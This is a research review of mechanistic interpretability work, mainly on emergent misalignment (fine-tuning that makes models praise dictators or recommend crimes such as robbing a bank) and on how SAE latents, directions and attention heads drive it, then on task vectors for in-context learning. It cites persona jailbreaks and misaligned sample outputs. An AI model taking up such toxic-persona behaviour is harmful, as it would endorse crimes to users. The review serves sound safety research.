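Studies of refusal usually start from a finished model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, can make a well-behaved model harmful, and researchers can then compare the model before and after the change. They have described the internal difference as a set of SAE latents, as a direction and as a few attention heads.

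In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then began praising dictators and recommending crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when the training requests said the same code was for a security course, so the code alone cannot explain it. The rate of misaligned answers also depended heavily on the questions used to test the model. It was 20% on eight selected questions but only 6% on a wider set of 48.

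Fine-tuning on bad advice also causes misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model. A reward is a single number, so it gives a model very little information about how to be malicious. The researchers suspect that training draws on something the model already represents.

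### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and calculated how much each latent's average activation was higher in the fine-tuned model. They encoded both models' activations with the SAE before subtracting, which avoided the errors that Mayne and colleagues found when researchers feed a steering vector to an SAE.

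They kept the 1,000 latents that had risen most and steered the original model with each one. For the most promising latents, they adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. They then selected the ten that produced the most misalignment under this limit. Subtracting these ten latents from the misaligned models made those models behave better.

Latent #10, numbered by how much it had risen, was the strongest of the ten. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it responds to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. Six of the other nine relate to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice, scathing reviews and descriptions of what not to do.

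These latents suggest why fine-tuning on a narrow task can cause broader misalignment. A model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning it to give bad medical advice could strengthen its representation of a reckless or malicious character, since such a character is more likely to give that advice. But the same character would also recommend crimes and praise dictators.

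The toxic persona latent also predicts misalignment in models that Wang and colleagues had not used to choose it. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The score rose when more of the examples were bad. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related result for an "evil" direction built top-down. Activations moved strongly along this direction when jailbreaks that invoked a persona succeeded, and stayed near their usual level when direct malicious requests failed. Because the two results come from different models, they show that the methods lead to similar predictions, but not that they found the same vector.

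The ten latents are more similar to one another than random latents are, but they have distinct directions and effects. Steering with the toxic persona latent makes GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while steering with a satire latent makes it state more falsehoods. Fine-tuned models also differed in the kinds of harm they produced, and none matched the pattern produced by any single latent. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight misaligned behaviors across eight open models and 13 datasets, and also found that models with similar overall scores often misbehaved in very different ways.

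Wang and colleagues say, from experience rather than a measured comparison, that SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler representation engineering did. They acknowledge that the problem was unusually easy, because they already knew what the bad behavior looked like and could grade it automatically. Around the same time, another team used a difference in means to find a direction that controlled the behavior. The SAE's main advantage was probably that its latents could be read. A difference in means would not have pointed to sarcasm unless somebody had thought to look for it.

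### Finding the latents that matter

The latents that change most need not be the ones that cause the misalignment. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore used attribution to choose candidates. For a latent with direction d, they estimate how much it contributed to a particular answer by

score = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

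Here a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the model's loss on the answer. The loss is low when the model gives the answer a high probability. The score is high when the latent's direction is more present than usual and adding more of it would make the answer more likely.

Suppose one latent is 4 units above its average but has no influence on the answer, while another is only 0.5 above its average but lowers the loss by 2 for each unit. The first has a score of 0 and the second a score of 1. A ranking by change in activation would probably put the first one higher. (Like other simple attribution scores, this one can miss latents with threshold effects.)

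Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied this method to a model they had fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers, each pair from the same model and prompt, and ranked the latents by the difference in score. Among the top 100, more latents could steer a model toward or away from misalignment than among the 100 whose activations had changed most, and the average effect was larger. The method needs only one model, so researchers can also use it without an earlier version to compare against.

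Dupre la Tour and Mossing repeated the analysis on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. Of the latents tested, the same one had the largest effect in both experiments. Adding it raised misalignment by 53% in one and undesirable validation by 40% in the other. They call it the "provocative" feature because it is most active on heated political writing and steering with it produces violent or extreme language.

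A latent that controls two such different behaviors probably represents something broader than either. It might influence how the model decides what to say, or it might mainly make the model's language more extreme, which a grader could count as misaligned in one test and as excessive agreement in the other. Either way, being the strongest latent for steering toward misalignment does not make it the model's "misalignment feature".

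Latents that weaken during fine-tuning also affect misalignment. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), Dupre la Tour searched the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most. The largest fall was in a latent that is most active on the token just before the assistant begins to answer. When he turned it back up, misalignment fell below 1% in every misaligned model, and less than 1% of answers were incoherent. Yet many of the latents that were best at restoring good behavior caused little misalignment when he turned them down in the original model.

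A difference in means combines both kinds of change, so adding it may work better than steering with either kind of latent alone. But we can't tell from its success which change mattered.

### A direction shared by several fine-tuned models

The best-known evidence for a single misalignment direction comes from Soligo and colleagues (2025). To compute the direction, they subtracted a misaligned model's average activations on its aligned answers from its average activations on its misaligned ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reviews their results. Directions from models trained on different kinds of bad advice had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one such direction at every layer reduced misalignment in one model from 17% to 0.25%, while removing it only at the layer it came from reduced misalignment to 4%. Removing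 the same direction from two models trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

These numbers are compatible with several latents. Suppose one dataset strengthens a toxic persona latent by 2 and a sarcasm latent by 1, while another strengthens the toxic persona latent by 2 and an understatement latent by 1. If the three latents are perpendicular, the two changes are (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Each has a length of √5, so their cosine is

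(2 × 2 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 1) / (√5 × √5) = 4/5 = 0.8

Removing the first direction from the second change leaves (0.4, −0.8, 1). This reduces the toxic persona component by 80% and leaves the understatement component unchanged. If most misaligned answers came from the toxic persona, their overall rate would fall sharply, and researchers could easily conclude that both models depended on one feature.

The published models may also resemble each other more than misaligned models usually do, because they were all small modifications of the same released model and their training sets all contained harmful advice. In the OpenAI study, GPT-4o models trained on insecure code had the most distinctive pattern of active latents. Comparing directions from models trained on insecure code with those from models trained on harmful advice would be a stronger test of whether the direction is shared.

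### Removing the subspace before misalignment develops

Soligo and colleagues built their direction from models that were already misaligned, while Nadaf looked in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for a structure that existed before misalignment. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with instructions describing the speaker as careful. Because only the instructions changed, any difference in the model's activations on the response had to come from the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, including code, Nadaf used these differences to find four directions, which together define a subspace.

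The four subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. Nadaf also built subspaces for writing style. The shared persona subspace overlapped with the shared style subspace by 0.182, so it is mostly separate from style.

Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5%. Conversely, adding the persona directions to the original model raised misalignment from 0.0% to 45.4% as their strength increased, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect.

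This is good evidence that a structure present before fine-tuning helps misalignment develop, but it is less clear what that structure is. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf points out that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. The random control also has a weakness, because a random subspace probably contains much less of the model's normal activity, so removing it is a milder intervention.

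Removing the subspace after fine-tuning had a much smaller effect, cutting misalignment by 36%. Removing Soligo and colleagues' direction eliminated nearly all of it in one model. Nadaf derived the subspace from descriptions of a speaker, while Soligo and colleagues derived their direction from misaligned answers, so fine-tuning may have added components that the descriptions did not capture. Nadaf also intervened at three layers, whereas Soligo and colleagues' most effective test covered every layer.

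### Why changing the gradient did nothing

Nadaf also tried to block the persona subspace in the weights. The gradient determines how each weight changes during training, and Nadaf removed the part of it that would let the trained matrices write directly into the subspace. Misalignment hardly changed, at 26.6% with this filter and 26.7% without it.

One explanation is that the changed weights can activate the persona directions indirectly. Suppose fine-tuning makes an early layer write more along a direction x, and an existing MLP in a later layer responds to x by writing along the persona direction p. The changed weights don't write along p, so the filter has nothing to remove, but p still becomes more active. Removing p from the activations works because it blocks this increase regardless of which weights caused it.

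Soligo and colleagues had found a similar gap. They trained only a very small addition to a model's weights, and the direction that this addition wrote had a cosine of 0.04 with their misalignment direction. The two were still somewhat related, because removing the misalignment direction from what the addition wrote reduced misalignment from 17% to 13%. A top-down direction is therefore likely to match the changed weights poorly even when both are involved in the same behavior.

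The two experiments do not match exactly, because Nadaf trained seven types of weight matrix in the activation experiment and only two in the gradient experiment. Nadaf also measured only one model. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), whose work Nadaf summarizes, removed a persona direction during fine-tuning in two other sizes of Qwen2.5. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6% in one and from 21.4% to 9.8% in the other. But when they subtracted a fixed amount of the persona vector at every step in a 7-billion-parameter model, misalignment rose from about 24% to 51%. They suggest that training overcompensated. Removing a direction holds its value at zero, while subtracting a fixed vector can push the value far below zero, leaving a shift for training to correct.

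Emergent misalignment is also harder to reproduce than these results suggest. Nadaf cites a study that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that conclusions about how easily models recover can depend on superficial details such as the length of the training answers. It also reports limited evidence for stable internal signatures. Nadaf replies that this second claim is based on how the added weights changed during training, not on interventions on activations. The reply is fair, but it does not show that the persona subspace would play the same role in models that rarely become misaligned.

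### Blocking latents during training

If several latents cause misalignment, keeping them from growing should prevent it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. Using a procedure similar to that of Wang and colleagues, they compared the original model with one trained on bad financial advice and selected 20 latents at layer 20. They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty:

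total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × penalty

Training penalizes latents linked to misalignment only when they become stronger than in the original model, and latents that protect against misalignment only when they become weaker. The penalty for each latent is the square of the change, and λ sets how strongly these penalties affect training.

Penalizing the same 20 latents reduced misalignment in models trained on six kinds of bad data, including insecure code and bad legal advice. At one setting of λ, misalignment fell by 93% on average, while success at the narrow task fell by about 4%. Penalizing random latents, or those that had changed most, worked less well or not at all. Nadaf's intervention eliminated the narrow behavior along with the broad misalignment, so the *BLOCK-EM* result is better evidence that the two can be separated.

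But misalignment gradually returned with longer training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu first checked whether training had changed the layers after layer 20 in a way that bypassed the penalty. Misalignment still returned when they froze those layers, so it did not require changes there. It disappeared when they replaced the activations at layer 20 with those of the original model for each generated token. They then repeated the search for latents on the newly misaligned model and found others at layer 20 that could steer its behavior. Penalizing the old and new latents together kept misalignment lower.

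The original 20 latents therefore covered only part of what the model could use to produce misalignment. One possible explanation is that many nearby directions can produce it, and the SAE divides that region into a somewhat arbitrary number of latents. Another is that the model has several separate features and uses a second when the first is blocked. We can't tell which is right from the return of misalignment, because in both cases blocking a few latents leaves other directions or features that can produce it.

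### The same attention heads in three models

A shared direction could come from different parts in each model. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the parts responsible for the misalignment in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports.

For each model, they computed a difference-in-means direction from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers. For each of the 368 attention heads before layer 23, they then inserted the head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far the activation at layer 23 turned toward that direction. They kept the five heads with the largest effects.

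Heads 1 and 4 of layer 21 and head 3 of layer 18 were in the top five for all three models. If each top five were chosen at random from the 368 heads, we would expect about 0.001 heads to appear in all three. Choosing only from the 96 heads in layers 17 to 22, where all the top heads lie, would raise the expected number to about 0.01.

Next, the researchers let each fine-tuned model write its own answers while they replaced the outputs of its five heads with those from the original model. For comparison, they did the same with ten sets of random heads from the same layers.

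| Training data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

In every model, the selected heads reduced misalignment more than any of the random sets did, without making the answers less coherent. The effect is clear for finance and sports but less certain for medicine, where the advantage over random heads was 10.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20.2.

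The three shared heads also seem to have a similar function in all three models. Haseeb and Tahir moved these heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another and recovered 59% to 119% of the heads' normal effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers.

These heads do not form a complete circuit. On ten validation prompts, inserting the outputs of all five into the original model closed about 22% of the gap along the misalignment direction for the medical model, 48% for finance and 52% for sports. Haseeb and Tahir did not test MLPs, which fine-tuning also changed. The experiment also does not show that training altered these heads themselves, since a head's output can change when its input from earlier layers changes.

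### How much the heads add to the evidence

The heads and the direction agree partly because Haseeb and Tahir chose heads that moved the activation toward the direction. This method could not have found a set of heads that caused misalignment in some other way. The replacement test adds information, because a head could move the activation toward the direction without affecting what the model writes. But the test confirms a prediction made from the direction and is not an independent discovery.

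The three directions were not independent either, because Haseeb and Tahir computed all of them from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written. Even without misaligned training, the original model would probably represent the difference between those answers in a similar way, and similar directions would tend to pick out similar heads. The recurrence of the three heads would be more convincing if each model had written its own answers.

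The final test also used only nine prompts. Each prompt had 16 answers per condition, which gives a fairly good estimate for those prompts but only weak evidence about others. The researchers accounted for this by resampling whole prompts when they calculated their intervals, but nine prompts cannot represent the variety that Domingues and colleagues found. For example, the selected heads might reduce illegal recommendations but not false statements.

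Finally, heads that matter for one task can matter for almost any task, as Li and Subramani found when they compared circuits for unrelated tasks. Haseeb and Tahir partly tested this by replacing the medical model's five heads in a version trained on good medical advice. Its preference between misaligned and aligned answers changed only slightly, from −0.151 to −0.147. But that model had little misalignment to remove, so it would be more informative to test whether the heads are also needed for a harmless trait, such as a formal style learned in fine-tuning.

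### Comparing latents and directions in the same model

The three main lines of evidence come from GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-3B, whose activations cannot be compared directly. Some studies have compared latents with a direction within the same model, but the matches are weak.

*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) attempts to repeat the OpenAI analysis in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The study took the difference between the average activations of a model trained on bad medical advice and those of the original, at the last token before the answer. From the 200 latents closest to this difference vector, it picked ten in each model that seemed relevant to misalignment, including latents for villains, manipulation and sarcasm. Removing the ten latents reduced misalignment considerably but did not eliminate it.

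The cosine similarity between the vector and each of these latents was only 0.079 to 0.134 in Llama and 0.077 to 0.141 in Qwen. With 4,096 dimensions and 131,072 latents to choose from, the best random match in Llama would be about 0.07. The selected latents are only slightly above that level.

Even together, the ten latents account for little of the vector. If they were perpendicular, their squared cosines with the vector would add up to the share of its squared length that they cover. That total is about 11% in Llama and 9% in Qwen, and the share would usually be lower if the latents overlapped.

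Some of the rest may come from fine-tuning in general. In Llama, the ten latents also rose surprisingly far in a model trained on good medical advice. Comparing the bad-advice model with the good-advice model, instead of with the original, would remove the changes they share. Picking ten interesting latents from 200 also depended on human judgment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticizes internal explanations of emergent misalignment for relying on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations, and this selection is open to that objection.

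*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) uses a method designed to find what fine-tuning changes. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE but learns one dictionary for two models, with a separate version of each latent's direction for each model. The paper's variant also trains some latents to reproduce the differences between the models' activations. Given two identical models, it found no latents with the imbalance that marks a real change.

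In misaligned versions of Llama and Qwen, one crosscoder study found a latent that controlled misalignment and another that controlled refusal. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared crosscoder latents with persona vectors. The highest cosine similarity was 0.380, so no single latent covered more than about 14% of a vector's squared length. The vector for an evil persona was related to several latents, including ones for violence and manipulation.

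The number of latents that control the behavior also depends on the size of the dictionary. In a dictionary of about 18,000 latents, Kassem and colleagues usually found one or two that controlled the behavior. In one of about 114,000, they found around six, each related to a different kind of harm. So we cannot infer how many features are involved in misalignment from the ten latents in GPT-4o or the 20 in Llama.

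These comparisons make it unlikely that the usual misalignment direction is a single SAE latent. They are weaker evidence against the idea that both methods detect the same group of features, since a vector that mixes many features will have a low cosine with each one. To test that idea, researchers need to check whether a small set of latents can reproduce the direction's effects and whether the shared heads write those latents.

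### Testing all three in one model

No study seems to have separately found the latents, the direction and the heads for emergent misalignment in the same model yet. Llama 3.1 8B would be a sensible place to start, because researchers already have SAEs for it and misaligned versions of it.

Researchers would have to run each of the three searches without using results from the other two. They could compute the direction from models trained on good and bad advice, choose latents by attribution, and choose heads by how much replacing them changes the probability of misaligned answers. Using different prompts for each search would prevent matches caused by a quirk of one dataset. They could then measure how much each head writes along the direction and how much it strengthens each latent, using patching to detect effects that pass through later MLPs.

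If misalignment depends mainly on one feature, replacing the heads should weaken the direction and the chosen latents together, and adding that feature back should restore most kinds of misaligned behavior. If it depends on several features, different heads should affect different latents. Replacing one head might then stop the model from recommending crimes but not from giving false medical advice. A single misalignment score could miss that difference, so the test would need to measure each kind of behavior separately.

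## Learning a task from examples in the prompt: vectors built from heads and vectors built from contrasts

In in-context learning, a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning or any other change to its weights. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", most language models continue with "slow", although nothing in the prompt names the task. Circuit analysis and representation-level methods have each produced a vector that can replace the examples. Adding this vector to the activations makes the model do the task on a prompt with no examples.

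### Two ways to replace the examples with a vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, first averaged the activations of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, at the last token of many antonym prompts. They added this average to the model's activations on a prompt that contained only a new word. At layer 12, this made GPT-J give the right antonym 24.3% of the time. But the average contains everything that such prompts have in common, so they then looked for the parts that represent the task.

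They first recorded each attention head's average output at the last token of a task's prompts. They then shuffled the answers, so that "hot" might appear with "small", and patched each head's average output, one head at a time, into runs on the shuffled prompts. A head's effect is how much this raises the probability of the right answer.

They averaged these effects over many tasks and kept the strongest heads, 10 out of 448 in GPT-J. For every task, the function vector is the sum of these same heads' average outputs on that task.

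Without examples in the prompt, GPT-J gave the right answer 5.5% of the time across six tasks. Adding the average activation raised this to 9.5%, and adding the function vector raised it to 57.5%. The tests used only questions that GPT-J could answer when it had ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. With the prompt 'The word "x", means', it raised the share of completions containing the antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%.

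Liu and colleagues introduced the in-context vector in the same year. Researchers can build it without examining individual parts of the model. As Brumley and colleagues describe the method, a researcher collects pairs of texts, such as a rude sentence and a polite version of it, and subtracts one text's activations from the other's. The vector is the main direction of these differences. The researcher adds it at every layer and token, but adds a function vector at only one layer, about a third of the way through the model.

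The residual stream is a sum, so the average activation on antonym prompts contains the average output of every earlier head and MLP. A function vector includes only the outputs of a few heads. A contrast vector includes the outputs of all these parts, minus whatever they also write on the comparison texts. If a few heads write the task and nothing else, and no later part has responded to them yet, both methods should give the same vector.

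### A direct comparison from 2024

Brumley and colleagues compared the function vector and the in-context vector in Llama 2-Chat 7B on six tasks. The function vector did better on all four tasks that have a definite answer (antonyms, synonyms, capital cities and capitalizing a word). The in-context vector did better on both tasks that concern the manner of a reply (removing the toxicity from a sentence and turning a negative review into a positive one).

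| Task | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalizing a word | 28.8% | 97.1% | 66.5% |
| Making a review positive | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |
| Removing toxicity (Llama 2 7B without chat training) | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |

The function vector steered the model the wrong way on reviews. It also did so on average in this toxicity test, but its results there varied by about 33 points in either direction.

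The in-context vector's scores in the last two rows overstate how well it works, because they come from a prompt format that damaged the model's writing. A measure of text variety, which falls with repetition, dropped from 3.52 to 2.37 on the review task. On the toxicity task, some outputs from another model were little more than the letter "A" and line breaks, which a classifier would not be expected to mark as toxic. Brumley and colleagues excluded the most repetitive outputs from grading. When they went back to Liu and colleagues' format, the text became much more fluent and the steering somewhat weaker, but the in-context vector still outperformed the function vector.

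Brumley and colleagues also tuned the two vectors unequally. For the in-context vector, they tried many strengths and numbers of examples and reported the best result. They used the function vector mainly at one layer, and at only one strength because other strengths made the output incoherent. Moving it to a later layer improved its average score on the behavioral tasks by 10.36%, and adding it at two middle layers improved the score by up to 21.36%. Some of the gap between the two vectors therefore comes from where they added the function vector.

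More importantly for the question of shared features, the study compared how well the vectors steer, not the angle between them. A function vector could point in the right direction and still steer poorly because it is too short or is added at the wrong layer.

Later work makes the split between precise and behavioral tasks look less general. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, built difference-in-means vectors from prompts with and without examples. With the best of these vectors, six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters produced the right past tense 82–98% of the time and the right plural 85–100% of the time. Accuracy on capitalization was 41–87% in the Llama and Gemma models but only 3–9% in the two Mistral models. Nadaf's setup was easier than Brumley and colleagues' because every prompt contained a hint such as "The opposite of" or "antonym". Even so, a contrast can capture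 something useful for a precise task.

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of vector on up to 36 models from 14 families: function vectors, which are built from selected heads, and task vectors, which use the whole activation at one layer. They varied the strength of the function vectors and the number of heads. Both kinds worked well in some models and poorly in others, so a result from Llama 2 alone is weak evidence about which approach suits which task.

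### Does concentration in a few heads explain the results?

Brumley and colleagues suggest that function vectors work when a task depends mainly on a few attention heads. They added up the effects of each task's 20 most influential heads, and the total was high for capital cities, where the function vector did well, and low for toxicity, where it did poorly. Broad behaviors may depend on too many parts of the model for any 20 heads to capture. A more general hypothesis is that the two approaches find the same thing when a behavior depends on few parts and different things when it depends on many.

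The correlation is only modest support for this. The total effect of the top heads measures their strength, not how concentrated the effect is in those heads. If the top 20 heads contribute 0.4 out of 0.8 on one task and 0.1 out of 0.1 on another, the second task is more concentrated but has the lower total. The correlation also follows partly from how a function vector is built, which is by summing outputs that raised the probability of the right answer when inserted one at a time. If those outputs had little effect separately, their sum will probably have little effect too, whatever the other heads do.

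Shuffling the answers creates another problem for behavioral tasks. In the review task, every answer is a positive sentence, so a shuffled prompt still shows the model that it should write something positive. A head that carries "be positive" would have little to restore, so its measured effect would be small even if the model relied on it completely. Shuffled examples are informative for precise tasks too. GPT-J answered 39.1% of Todd and colleagues' questions correctly with shuffled examples, compared with 5.5% without any. The measure also covers only the next token, while the tone of a reply develops over a whole sentence. Low scores for behavioral tasks may therefore be due more to the way the effect is measured than to the way the model works.

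It is also not obvious that spreading a behavior over many heads should separate the two vectors. Suppose 100 heads each write 0.02 of a feature f when the task is present. A clean contrast gives 2f. A function vector built from 20 of the heads gives 0.4f, which has the same direction and only needs to be five times stronger. The vectors separate if those 20 heads also write other things. If the unrelated part has a length of 1 and is perpendicular to f, the function vector's cosine with f falls to

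0.4 / √(0.4² + 1²) ≈ 0.37

and making it five times stronger adds 2f along with five units of unrelated material. That could explain why Brumley and colleagues got incoherent text when they changed the strength. On this account, what matters is how much of the selected heads' output concerns the task, and having few heads helps only because each of them then carries more of it.

### Different searches pick different heads

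Even methods that start from a model's components identify different heads as important. An older account explains in-context learning through induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. If "Paris" followed "France" once in a prompt, an induction head raises the probability of "Paris" the next time "France" appears. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued for this account, with evidence mostly from very small models.

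Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by each measure did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and this correlation between the two scores had misled earlier research. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, accuracy on tasks with ten examples fell about as much as when they removed random heads, at least in models with over a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

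The earlier studies also used a different measure, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters. Both groups of researchers called what they measured "in-context learning", and much of their disagreement disappears once the two measures have different names. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads early in training.

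The heads also depend on how the prompt presents the task. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, built function vectors from written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city", as well as from examples. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had only 4 in common in Llama 3.1 8B and 7 in Llama 3.2 3B. Chance would give about 0.4 in the 8B model, so the overlap is partial but more than chance would explain. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes another kind of task representation, whose heads in Llama 3.1 8B are largely separate from the function-vector heads.

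In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) come closest to comparing parts across the two approaches. They studied seven concepts, including antonyms and translation, each presented in open-ended English, in another language and as multiple choice. They first ranked heads by causal effect, as Todd and colleagues had done, then searched for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a concept, regardless of format. The second search resembles top-down work because they started from a concept and looked for activity that tracked it, although it also produced a list of heads. Across four models, the two top-20 lists shared between 0 and 4 heads.

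Opiełka and colleagues summed the second set of heads into a concept vector. They tested it and the function vector on prompts that mixed antonyms with French translation. For the word "salty", a function vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points in Llama 3.1 70B, and a concept vector raised it by 49. When the examples were multiple choice, the function vector mainly promoted an opening bracket, while the concept vector still raised "sweet" by 35 points. In general, function vectors worked better when the examples had the same format as the test prompt, and concept vectors were more consistent when the format changed.

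Function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular across formats, but this need not mean that the model has a separate antonym feature for each format. Within a format, function vectors had an average cosine of 0.90 with one another, mostly across different concepts. If each is the sum of a shared part of length s and a perpendicular part of length c that is specific to its concept, then

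cosine = s² / (s² + c²) = 0.90

so the shared part makes up about 90% of the vector's squared length, and only 10% distinguishes antonyms from translation. A function vector contains this material because nothing in Todd and colleagues' method subtracts what the heads write for every task. Subtracting the average function vector for a format would remove most of it and allow a fairer comparison. It would not explain why the two searches chose different heads, however. Opiełka and colleagues also moved activations between formats when they measured causal effects, and the search returned the same function-vector heads as before.

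In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) chose the heads whose output on a task differed most from what their average attention would predict, without measuring the heads' effect on the answer. Vectors built from these differences steered about as well as standard function vectors. This weakens the worry that function vectors work only because their heads are chosen for their effect on the answer. It also shows that a baseline can be subtracted head by head, which combines a contrast with a search for components.

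### From a task vector to a circuit

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, traced one behavior from a vector to a circuit. They averaged Gemma 1 2B's whole layer-12 activation at the arrow in prompts such as "hot → cold" and asked which SAE latents the average contained. When they ran the average directly through the SAE, they got more than ten latents, most of them irrelevant, much as Mayne and colleagues had found with steering vectors. They therefore used gradient descent to adjust the latents' strengths, preserving the vector's effect on the task while penalizing total strength. Across several models and SAEs, this removed 50–80% of the active latents with little loss of effect.

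Many of the remaining latents were clearly related to the task. In ordinary text, for example, the antonym latent is active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the second antonym. Kharlapenko and colleagues call these task-execution latents, and most of them improved only one task or a group of closely related tasks.

They then used attribution to search for a circuit among the latents in the later part of the model. The task-execution latents and a second group, task-detection latents, both had large effects there. Task-detection latents are active on the answers in the examples, where the model can first detect that a pair of words fits a task. Removing a task's detection latents substantially weakened its execution latents in all but two tasks. Damaging the circuit for one task left most unrelated tasks intact.

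Latents taken from an average activation reappeared in a circuit search, which is the best evidence in this area that the two approaches can find the same features. Both searches used SAEs from the same collection, so they could have shared its mistakes. Gradient descent can also find combinations that steer for the wrong reasons, as Hewitt's vectors showed. But the antonym latent is also active on "hot and cold" in ordinary text, which gradient descent on steering prompts could not have caused.

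Keeping 500 nodes gave an average faithfulness of 0.6, so the circuits were not especially small, but 10 to 60 nodes were enough when the researchers restricted the test to layers 11 and 12. Whether a task runs through few parts therefore depends on which layers and kinds of parts one counts.

Work on heads also explains how the examples combine. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, blocked attention in Gemma 2 2B so that the last token could attend to only one example and the question, and extracted a function vector for each example. A weighted sum of these vectors had an average cosine of at least 0.925 with the vector from the full prompt and kept most of that vector's effect. The weights depend on where the heads attend. When some examples fit two possible tasks, the heads attended more to the unambiguous ones, and information passed between examples strengthened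 this tendency. A contrast between whole activations would capture the result of this weighting but not how the model computed it.

### How to test the concentration hypothesis

No study seems to have measured the cosine between a function vector and an in-context vector for the same task. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to build both from the same examples, compare them at the same layer and token, and subtract from each the average over other tasks in the same format. They would also need to test the effects of both vectors over the same range of strengths and layers. Cosine alone would not be enough, because Nadaf found that, once the task was known, it added almost nothing to predictions of whether a vector would work on differently worded prompts.

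Concentration also needs a better measure, such as the share of the total effect that comes from the top 20 heads, and heads that help should be counted separately from heads that hurt. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied three small Pythia models that inferred rules from examples, and found some heads that supported the right answer and others that suppressed it. In one case, removing the supporting heads changed the score for the right answer by −0.25, removing the suppressing heads changed it by +0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged. Measuring only the combined effect would make these heads seem unimportant. For behavioral tasks, the corrupted prompts should also remove the behavior itself, for example by mixing negative answers into the review task, and the score should cover the whole reply.

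Comparing different tasks will always leave other explanations open, since capital cities and polite rewriting differ in much more than how many heads they depend on. The directions from individual pairs may also be more similar for some tasks than for others, and steering works better when they are. Holding the task fixed would be more informative. Yin and Steinhardt tracked function-vector heads as they emerged during the training of Pythia models, so researchers could build both vectors at each stage and check whether they become more similar as the task comes to depend on fewer heads.

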